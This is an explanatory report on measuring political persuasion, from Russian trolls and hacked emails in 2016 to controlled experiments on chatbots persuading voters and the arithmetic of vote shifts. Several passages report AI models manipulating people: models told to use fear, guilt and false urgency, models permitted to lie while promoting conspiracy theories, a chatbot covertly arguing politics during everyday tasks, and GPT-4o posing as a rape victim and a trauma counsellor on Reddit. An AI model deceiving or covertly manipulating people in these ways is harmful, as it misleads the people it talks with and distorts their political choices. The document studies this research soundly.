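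This is a better design than a comparison of trends, but the result is still fragile. The researchers used seven holidays a year and about two years of betting data from before the election. That gave them only around 14 holidays, and ordinary news on a few of them could produce the pattern. One of them, 8 March 2016, was also the day of the Michigan primary. When the researchers counted 2 to 6 January as holidays too, the effect shrank. Betting prices are also traders' forecasts, which can move without any voter changing their mind. Even if the holidays did matter, the trolls might not be responsible, because other Russians take holidays too. Almond and colleagues mention a cybersecurity firm's finding that a group of suspected Russian government hackers also seemed to stop work on those days.

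### How many people a study would need

The disagreement between these studies is less surprising given how small an effect could have changed the outcome in 2016. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, a figure that the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson (2019) uses in *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016*. Clinton needed all three states. People there cast about 13.9 million votes, so the combined margin was 0.56% of the total. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so about 39,000 switches, or 0.28% of voters, would have been enough if they had been divided among the states according to each state's margin.

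Suppose that researchers want to detect a shift of that size by comparing two equal groups, one that saw the campaign and one that did not. By convention, they want 80% power and treat a result as significant at the 5% level. If about half of each group votes for the candidate, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 3.92 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, written as a fraction, so 1 pp is 0.01. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, where a standard error is the typical size of the random error. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the estimate to be significant four times in five. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that is split evenly.

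| True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 7 pp | 800 |
| 3 pp | about 4,400 |
| 1 pp | 39,200 |
| 0.28 pp | 500,000 |

Because the difference is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If the 1,496 people in Eady and colleagues' sample had formed two equal groups of 748, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would have been about 7 percentage points, or about 26 times the shift that could have decided the election.

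The real study did considerably better than this, mainly because the researchers knew which candidate people had preferred in April. Most voters never change sides, so their earlier preference predicts most of the variation in how they vote, and only the unpredicted part acts as noise. If the correlation between the earlier preference and the final vote is r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². If r is 0.9, a made-up but reasonable value, the study needs only 19% as many people. Two groups of 748 could then detect about 3 pp, and detecting 0.28 pp would take 95,000 people in each group instead of 500,000.

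The calculation is only a rough guide to the study for other reasons too. Exposure was not randomly assigned, and it ranged from zero to tens of thousands of posts rather than dividing people into two equal groups. The estimate of −0.18 pp is also an average over everyone in the sample, including people who had no Russian posts in their feeds, so it is smaller than the effect on a heavily exposed person would be.

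A better way to judge the result is to compare the top of its interval, 0.78 pp, with the shift that would have changed the outcome. Eady and colleagues compare their estimates with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 pp. That margin overstates the shift needed, because each switched vote changes the margin by two, so a shift of 0.39 pp among Wisconsin's voters would have been enough. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, so a larger share of them would have had to switch. If they voted at the same rate as everybody else, a shift of 0.28% among all voters would have required about 1.3% of them to switch (0.28 divided by 0.21).

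Since 1.3 is well above 0.78, the study is reasonable evidence that the Russian posts on Twitter did not decide the election by directly persuading the people who received them. This conclusion assumes that the comparison has no hidden bias and that a national sample is a fair guide to three states. The posts may still have had an effect too small to change the result, even in a race this close. Eady and colleagues stress that their data are observational, so they can't confidently call the relationships causal.

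### Advertisers have the same problem

Companies can show their advertisements to a random half of a large population, which no researcher could ethically do with Russian propaganda, but they still struggle to find out whether their advertising works. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, which together had spent $2.8 million on digital advertisements. The experiments typically had more than a million customers each, according to a World Bank blog post about an earlier version of the paper. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company might be unable to tell whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

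Individual spending varies a lot compared with the effect of an advertisement. Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. In an invented example, customers spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation of $70, and an advertisement has to raise the average by 35 cents to pay for itself. By the same formula, with the variance of spending in place of 0.25, the advertiser needs about 630,000 people in each group just to tell that advertisement apart from a useless one.

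Votes vary less than purchases do, but influence operations are harder to study in other ways. A shop records every sale, while a survey relies on what people say about their votes. Without random assignment, a hidden 0.3 percentage point difference between the groups would also be as large as the effect that mattered in 2016, and surveying more people would not remove it.

### What the null results leave open

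Some press coverage went further than the evidence. The Intercept's *Those Russian Twitter Bots Didn't Do $#!% in 2016, Says New Study* (2023) first reports, correctly, that Eady and colleagues found no evidence of a meaningful effect. A few paragraphs later, it reports that they found the campaign "had no effect". The article does point out that the study covered only tweets, not Facebook, Instagram or the hacked Democratic emails.

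Facebook is a large omission, because it had about 3.5 times as many American users as Twitter in 2016 and the IRA could buy advertisements there aimed at particular groups. According to Ingram (2023), in *On Russian bots and Twitter's influence*, some readers objected to the study's focus on Twitter because they considered Facebook the main channel for foreign influence. One IRA post there, which claimed that most veterans disapproved of Clinton, drew more than 737,000 likes, reactions and comments. But in the last five weeks of the campaign, the advertisements targeted at Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin reached only about 1,000 people, according to The Washington Post. Advertisements were only part of the IRA's activity on Facebook, though, and no study of Twitter feeds can measure the effects of the rest.

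The null results also can't rule out an effect on turnout among the groups that the IRA targeted. Jamieson describes advertisements that told Black Americans not to vote, and others that falsely told them they could vote by text message. Of the 40 IRA advertisements on Facebook that were shown more than 10,000 times in October 2016, 28 were aimed at Black users. Eady and colleagues included abstention in their broadest measure, but a representative sample of 1,496 Americans would contain only about 180 Black adults. If they were split into two equal groups, the survey could detect a difference in turnout only if it was at least about 20 percentage points. It could not detect an effect of 2 percentage points, which would matter a great deal in Detroit or Milwaukee.

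Even some exposure to the Russian tweets is missing, because people could see them without using Twitter. *The Twitter Exploit* (2018) searched 33 major American media outlets and found that 32 had embedded at least one IRA tweet, in a total of 116 articles during and after the election. Someone who read one of these articles would still count as unexposed if no Russian post had appeared in their feed.

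Eady and colleagues add that the operation may have done its greatest damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, since doubts about the 2016 result may have made people more willing to believe later claims of fraud. Their survey did not measure this.

### The hacked emails

The most serious argument that Russia did change the result, which Jamieson makes at length in *Cyberwar* (2018), rests on hacking as well as trolls. Russian military officers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, and passed them to WikiLeaks, which published them. Jamieson starts from research that she and her colleagues did on the elections of 2000 and 2008, which found that a candidate tends to lose support when the balance of messages in the media turns against them. She argues that in 2016 the trolls tilted that balance on social media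 and the hackers tilted it in the news. Up to one voter in eight was still undecided as election day approached, and the margin was tiny, so a small tilt could have changed the result.

Jamieson can show in detail how the hacked emails changed the news. On the afternoon of 7 October 2016, US intelligence officials announced that Russia was behind the hacking. About an hour later, The Washington Post published a recording of Trump boasting about groping women. Within another half hour, WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails. The emails soon displaced the announcement about Russia in the news and gave reporters something damaging about Clinton to set against the recording. Mehlman-Brightwell (2020) notes in a review, *Kathleen Hall Jamieson, Cyberwar*, that debate moderators later turned hacked material into questions for Clinton.

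All of this is consistent with the Twitter studies, since the emails reached voters mainly through American journalists. A respondent with no Russian posts in their feed could have heard about the emails every night for a month. Even The Washington Post's article, which harshly dismisses claims that the trolls were powerful, accepts that the leaks had some influence.

Jamieson's argument is weakest at its last step, from changed coverage to changed votes. She has evidence that the coverage changed and evidence from earlier elections that coverage can move votes, but no estimate of how many votes this coverage moved in the three states. In PBS NewsHour's *Why this author says it's highly probable Russian interference swung the 2016*, she calls it highly probable, though not certain, that Russia changed the outcome. She is less confident about the trolls, and calls the case that they reached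 the right voters in those states "tentative".

A larger survey would not fill this gap, because the emails were national news and almost every voter had some exposure to them, which leaves no control group. Comparing voters before and after the release doesn't work well either, because so much else happened in the same month. Eleven days before the election, the FBI's director, James Comey, announced that the bureau was looking at newly found emails connected with its earlier investigation of Clinton. Research by Thomas Patterson, cited by Jamieson, attributes the increase in negative reporting on Clinton in the last two weeks to that story, which accounted for 100 articles, 46 of them on front pages. A voter who turned against Clinton after a month of headlines about emails might not have been able to say which emails had changed their mind.

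## Measuring AI persuasion in controlled experiments

Researchers can randomly assign people to political conversations with a chatbot, which was impossible with the Russian posts of 2016. The largest experiments of 2025 and 2026 included well over 100,000 people in total, enough to make the estimates fairly precise. The drawback is that the researchers arranged the conversations and paid people to take part.

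### The standard design

Most of these experiments resemble those by Akbulut and colleagues, with ratings from 0 to 100 before and after a chat. The main difference is that the control group usually has a neutral chat about something other than politics, instead of reading slanted cards. The researchers then compare the groups with an equation of roughly this form:

final rating = a + b × first rating + d × T + error

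T is 1 for people who had the persuasive chat and 0 for everyone else, so d is the persuasive effect in percentage points. The first rating is included only to reduce noise, like the April preferences in the Twitter study by Eady and colleagues.

The choice of control group can change the measured effect of AI persuasion threefold. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of chatting with it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with no persuasion, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. The conversation's effect was therefore about 9 points compared with no persuasion, or about 3 compared with the message. The larger figure applies to a campaign that would otherwise not have contacted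 someone, and the smaller one to a campaign that replaces a leaflet with a chatbot.

The measured effect also depends on which issues are tested. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment on warning people about persuasion, used 60 British policy positions on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. This was a sensible choice because testing whether a warning reduced persuasion required a sizeable effect to begin with, but an average over those 60 positions would overstate how persuasive chatbots are in general.

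Participants' starting views also affect the result, because someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot with every persuasive feature switched on would move people by 15.9 points on average, but would move those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. A study that recruited only people who disagreed would report the larger number for the same chatbot. The timing of the last question matters at least as much, because most headline figures come from ratings that people gave minutes after the chat, when the effect is probably at its largest.

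### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 political issues and varied several features of the chatbot to find out which ones mattered.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
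| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, in place of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Personalisation had the smallest effect, although much of the public worry about political AI has concerned messages tailored to each voter.

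The instruction to use facts worked better than any of the psychological strategies. Moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (a technique campaigners use in long doorstep conversations) did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

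An automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but claims were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers estimated that 30% of claims would be inaccurate with the most persuasive combination of features, compared with 16% on average.

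This doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of making so many claims. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

False claims seem to matter more when the facts are against the persuader. A model can argue for higher taxes using only true statements, but it would struggle to argue that way that the moon landing was faked. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. When allowed to lie, the models could raise belief as well as lower it. Models told to give only accurate information were far less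 effective at promoting the theories.

Researchers still disagree about how general the information effect is. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that asking models for information made some more persuasive but made OpenAI's less persuasive. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A year earlier, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had found a chatbot no more persuasive than a short campaign video.

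Studies similarly disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive chats were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a true advantage of about 3 points, so the conflicting results may reflect a difference in statistical power more than a contradiction.

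### Arguing for candidates in real elections

People's views on policy are easier to change than their loyalty to a well-known politician. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations consisted of a few exchanges and took about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

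In the United States, Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris model moved almost 4 points towards her, while Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump model moved a little over 2 points towards him. The shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about 10 points. Brewminate reports these figures, along with a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in which opinions moved by roughly 10 to 14 points.

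The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, so the chatbot could tell them little they didn't know. But the countries also differ in other ways, and the experiments did not isolate this factor. Even the American effect was larger than the usual effect of video advertisements.

The experiment could have influenced a real election, so the researchers chose at random which candidate the AI favoured to keep the overall effect close to neutral. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) adds that they told participants they were talking to an AI and debriefed them afterwards. The researchers also instructed the models to stay truthful, but the models still made mistakes, and made more for some candidates than for others. Two commentators quoted by Nature Asia (2025) considered this imbalance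 an uncomfortable implication of the study.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Comparing a chatbot with a neutral chat can show that it persuades, but not whether it persuades better than the people a campaign could already hire. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. The researchers, many of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, matched each participant live with either a model or a human, without telling them which.

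The researchers recruited three groups of skilled opponents. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The second group were the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 ordinary online workers. The third were specialists from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

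| Persuader | Effect compared with a neutral chat (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI led the elite debaters by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

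The debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

Limiting the AI to human length and speed made much more difference. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

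This supports the explanation from 2025 that the volume of information accounts for most of the persuasive effect. It isn't conclusive, because the restriction changed the length and the delay together and also made the partner seem more human. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

A campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down, so the chatbot's full lead over the canvassers is the relevant one for long text conversations. That lead may not carry over to settings where people don't read 300-word replies, such as the comments under a post on X. The canvassers also had to type, so they lacked any advantage that a voice or face might have given them.

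Keeping participants unaware of who they were talking to may also have affected the lead. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to a language model but some believed it was human. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may be more willing to argue with a machine about immigration.

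### The donation test

In the last of the 2026 experiments, persuaders tried to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. That range is wide partly because only 341 people had the neutral chat. If the 14.7 pence difference is right, the AI was between about 2 and 11 times as effective.

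Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence of how people make real donations. The participants had also received the pound from the researchers minutes earlier, and many people give away such money more readily than their own. Still, donating meant giving up real money, unlike answering on a rating scale.

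### Manipulative cues and changed minds

All of these experiments measure how much people were persuaded, but they mostly don't measure whether the persuader used fair methods. In experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues measured both. They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition they told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

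A second model searched the replies from the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not.

The researchers measured whether participants crossed the midpoint of the scale or became surer of a view they already leaned towards. They also asked participants to act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The non-profits and investment funds were fictitious, but participants did not know this until the end.

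The results are odds ratios. In an invented example, 20% of people who read information cards change sides, so their odds of changing are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Among people who talk to the AI, 33% change sides, so their odds are about 0.5 and the odds ratio is about 2. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a change of sides but a move from 10 to 45 does not, so these odds ratios can't be compared directly with the average shifts in other studies.

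In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards did, though not significantly more donations. The version that used manipulative cues more than three times as often did no better than the other.

People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned another group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, if the model appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it, guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

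Results from one subject or country also did not generalize well to others. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version with the milder instructions strengthened people's existing leanings less often than the cards did. This may be because the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were more convincing than the cards on other subjects. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so British and American samples, which dominate this research, may not represent voters elsewhere.

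### How long the effects last

A campaign that persuades someone in March needs the effect to last until November. Researchers in several studies have followed up with their participants, with the following results.

| Study | What people discussed | Time since the chat | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy, with GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | Candidates and a ballot measure, with AI | More than a month | About a third |
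| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy, with AI | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy, with humans | 5–10 months | About 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Donations, with AI | About 4.5 months | None detected |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The interval around the later figure runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so about 3% to 26% of the original effect may have remained. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and roughly two-thirds of the participants answered it.

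Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of the remaining effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies with different models, but a forecast that assumed a constant rate of loss would be far too low in the long run.

Changes to some beliefs may last longer than changes to opinions on policy. A 2024 experiment, which Linch summarises, used conversations with GPT-4 to reduce belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that a model could make them more confident.

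Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If each conversation shifted opinion by another 13 points and most of that shift then faded, regular contact could still keep opinion well away from where it started. But later conversations might change opinion very little if people heard the same arguments every time.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot people use for everyday tasks, such as recipes and homework, also tries to change their political views. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third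 used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

The 21 points are not directly comparable to the 13 points in the contest with the debaters, because they measure changed yes-or-no answers rather than movement along a 0 to 100 scale. Assuming that ratings on such a scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the open conversation would have moved people by about 11 points and the covert arguments by about 1. The effect of the open conversation therefore looks ordinary for this kind of experiment, and the covert effect looks unusually small.

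Secrecy probably doesn't explain the difference, because hiding the intent to persuade usually makes persuasion more effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people beforehand that the model was meant to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. Simply labeling it as an AI had little effect.

A better explanation is that the covert chatbot had few chances to argue and could not argue forcefully when it did. Most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If a tenth of the group had one exchange as persuasive as the open conversation and the rest never raised the subject, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the researchers found. The same average could also come from everyone hearing a few weak arguments. In either case, a chatbot cannot make 37 factual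 claims in 15 minutes without being noticed, and the number of claims seems to be what makes chatbots persuasive.

Fading probably also contributed, since the covert arguments were spread over eight weeks and the effects of some would have worn off by the end. The open conversation may also have prompted some people to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which a hidden argument can't do.

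Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is convincing for general-purpose assistants, where the user chooses the subject, but less so for operators who approach people themselves. The operators behind the cloned Telegram account of an Iranian activist, for example, hid their identity and could raise politics whenever they liked.

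An unauthorised experiment on Reddit shows how different those two kinds of secrecy can be. According to Linch, researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post under invented identities in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. Readers there expected attempts to change their minds, but did not know that an AI was writing. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Overall, the accounts appear to have changed minds more often than about 98% of human users.

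### From the experiment to a real campaign

Experiments pay people to take part, but getting anyone to listen is the hardest problem a campaign has. The typical conversation in the contest with the debaters lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long without being paid. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the election experiments, calls getting people to engage at all a high bar, according to AIhub. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese account of a feature in the journal Science, reports a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If those 73 had each moved by 13 points, the average shift across all 8,000 would have been about 0.1 points.

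Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that research on AI persuasion has mostly studied attitude change in people who had no choice about receiving the message. It leaves out whether those people consider such outreach legitimate, and a voter who resents hearing from a campaign's chatbot can close the window.

Participants may also shift their answers to be helpful. In the election experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to see. Comparing them with a control group that had a neutral chat doesn't remove this demand effect, because the control group got no such hint. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can't easily explain a shift still visible months later. That holds for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the 11 points that disappeared could include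 some politeness along with real persuasion that people forgot. The demand effect is less likely to explain the AI's lead over the debaters, since both groups had a partner plainly trying to change their minds.

Unfamiliar issues make persuasion look easier than it usually is. Someone who has never thought about a detail of planning law can move 15 points after hearing three facts, and may move back just as easily after hearing three others. The AI's advantage over the debaters was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Participants in these experiments also hear only one side and answer immediately, whereas in a real campaign the other side would be talking to them too.

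Agreeing with a statement is different from acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to take real steps such as signing a petition with their name and email address or donating money. A later paper on expert persuaders, by some of the same researchers, cites this work as showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act. The conversations that change attitudes most on a 0 to 100 scale may therefore be the wrong ones for a campaign that needs volunteers or turnout.

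The conspiracy experiments found a similar split. Models that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief in them about as much as models that argued against the theories lowered it, but only the models arguing against them had much effect on what participants then wrote in mock social media posts. Measuring belief alone would not have revealed this difference.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that if chatbots were better persuaders than any human, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using them with visible results. He finds no evidence of this. That is evidence against very large effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones, which are hard to detect in a real campaign. Nobody has yet studied a campaign that used AI the way researchers studied the Russian operation.

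## Turning a measured effect into an estimate of votes

Without such a study, anyone who wants to know how many votes an AI campaign could shift has to combine the effect from an experiment with a guess about how many people the campaign would talk to. The calculation has this form:

vote shift = N × r × g × d × p − w

N is the number of voters, r is the share of them that the campaign reaches, and g is the share of those reached who engage with it, for instance by answering a chatbot's text message. d is the effect on vote choice among those who engage, written as a fraction, and p is the share of that effect that lasts until election day. The last term, w, is the number of votes that opponents win back.

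The numbers in this example are illustrative, though the effect and its persistence are similar to those in some of the experiments. The example assumes that opponents win back none of the votes.

| | Little attention | A lot of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share reached | 5% | 50% |
| Share of those who engage | 10% | 50% |
| People who engage | 50,000 | 2,500,000 |
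| Votes changed at first (3 pp) | 1,500 | 75,000 |
| Votes still changed on election day (40%) | 600 | 30,000 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in both columns, but the second campaign shifts 50 times as many votes. If the first campaign doubled its chatbot's persuasiveness, it would still shift only 1,200 votes.

Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose each of the four factors after N could be double or half its true value. If all four erred in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 9,600 votes when the estimate is 600. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about four, giving a range of 150 to 2,400 votes. A single-number forecast is therefore far more precise than its inputs allow.

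The formula also assumes that the people who engage are as persuadable as the experiment's paid volunteers. But people who answer a political text from a stranger probably care more about politics than average, and many will have already decided how to vote.

### Attitude points, votes and margins

A switched vote moves the margin by two votes, as in the 2016 calculation, while a vote from a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home moves it by one. If all 30,000 changed votes in the example were switches and everybody voted, the margin would move by 60,000 votes, or 0.6% of the total, about the same as the combined margin in the three states that decided the 2016 US election. The smaller campaign would move it by 0.012%.

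The effect d has to be an effect on votes, but most experiments measure attitudes. Suppose a chatbot moves every voter 4 points towards a candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. Only voters who started less than 4 points below the midpoint change their vote. If 1% of voters are in that range, the 4-point shift in attitudes raises the candidate's vote share by 1 percentage point.

Participants in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* also said how they would vote if the election were held that day, so the paper's supplement allows a direct comparison between changes in attitude and changes in voting intention. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by almost 4 points on the attitude scale, but it raised the share of all its participants who said they would vote for Harris by only 2.1 percentage points. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's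 share by 1.4 points. In Canada, the standard chatbots raised Mark Carney's share by 5.0 points and Pierre Poilievre's by 7.2. In Poland, support for each candidate was 6 to 9 points higher among people who had talked to that candidate's chatbot than among people who had talked to the opponent's, so the difference combines the effects of both chatbots.

Some of the American change may have come from turnout. Each chatbot raised its own side's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, mostly among people who were not already certain to vote, and did not significantly discourage the other side. All of these figures measure intentions that people stated right after the conversation, and the American vote-choice analysis was exploratory.

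They also give a rough idea of w. If both American campaigns had used these chatbots on equal numbers of voters, Harris would have gained 2.1 votes per hundred conversations and Trump 1.4, so Trump's campaign would have cancelled about two-thirds of Harris's gain. The two estimates are close enough that the true gains could have been equal.

### The persuasion rate

A small change in votes can mean that a message was weak, or that it was strong and few people saw it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence from economics, separate these possibilities with the persuasion rate, an estimate of the percentage of people who changed their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already doing what it asked:

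f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message, and y₀ is the share who would take the action without any message. In the review's example, a mailing raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received it and 80% of people would have voted without it, the rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

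The persuasion rate is a better measure than the change in vote share for comparing messages whose audiences differed in size or started with different levels of support. Fox News raised the Republican vote share in 2000 by about 0.4 percentage points in towns whose cable systems carried it. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, the independent channel NTV shifted votes by 2.2 percentage points where people could receive it. NTV's effect was about five times as large, but the persuasion rates are similar, at 11.6% for Fox News and 10.2% for NTV, because far more people in the areas with access watched NTV.

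The persuasion rate also helps in applying a result to a different electorate. If a chatbot's effect is 3 points where half of voters already support the candidate, its persuasion rate is 6%. Where 80% already support the candidate, the same rate implies an effect of only 1.2 points, because fewer people remain to be won over. The vote shift is a better measure of the damage a particular campaign did, since a message with a persuasion rate of 50% changed at most five votes if only ten people saw it.

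The usual calculation is flawed even as a measure of a message's strength. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later paper on the statistics, defines the causal rate of persuasion as the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts after receiving it. The usual calculation generally does not estimate this rate and often overstates it.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

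Persuading people to vote seems to be much easier than persuading them to vote for someone else. In a 1998 New Haven experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%. Canvassers reached only 27% of the households they tried, which implies a persuasion rate of 15.6%. The standard benchmark for candidate choice is *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2017), which combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact in American general elections is zero.

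In existing experiments, the average effect of contact within two months of election day was 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one vote for every 800 people contacted, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Kalla and Broockman ran their own studies with a national canvassing organisation to rule out the possibility that voters had never noticed the message. Canvassers spoke to each voter face to face, and nearly all of these studies still found no effect on vote choice.

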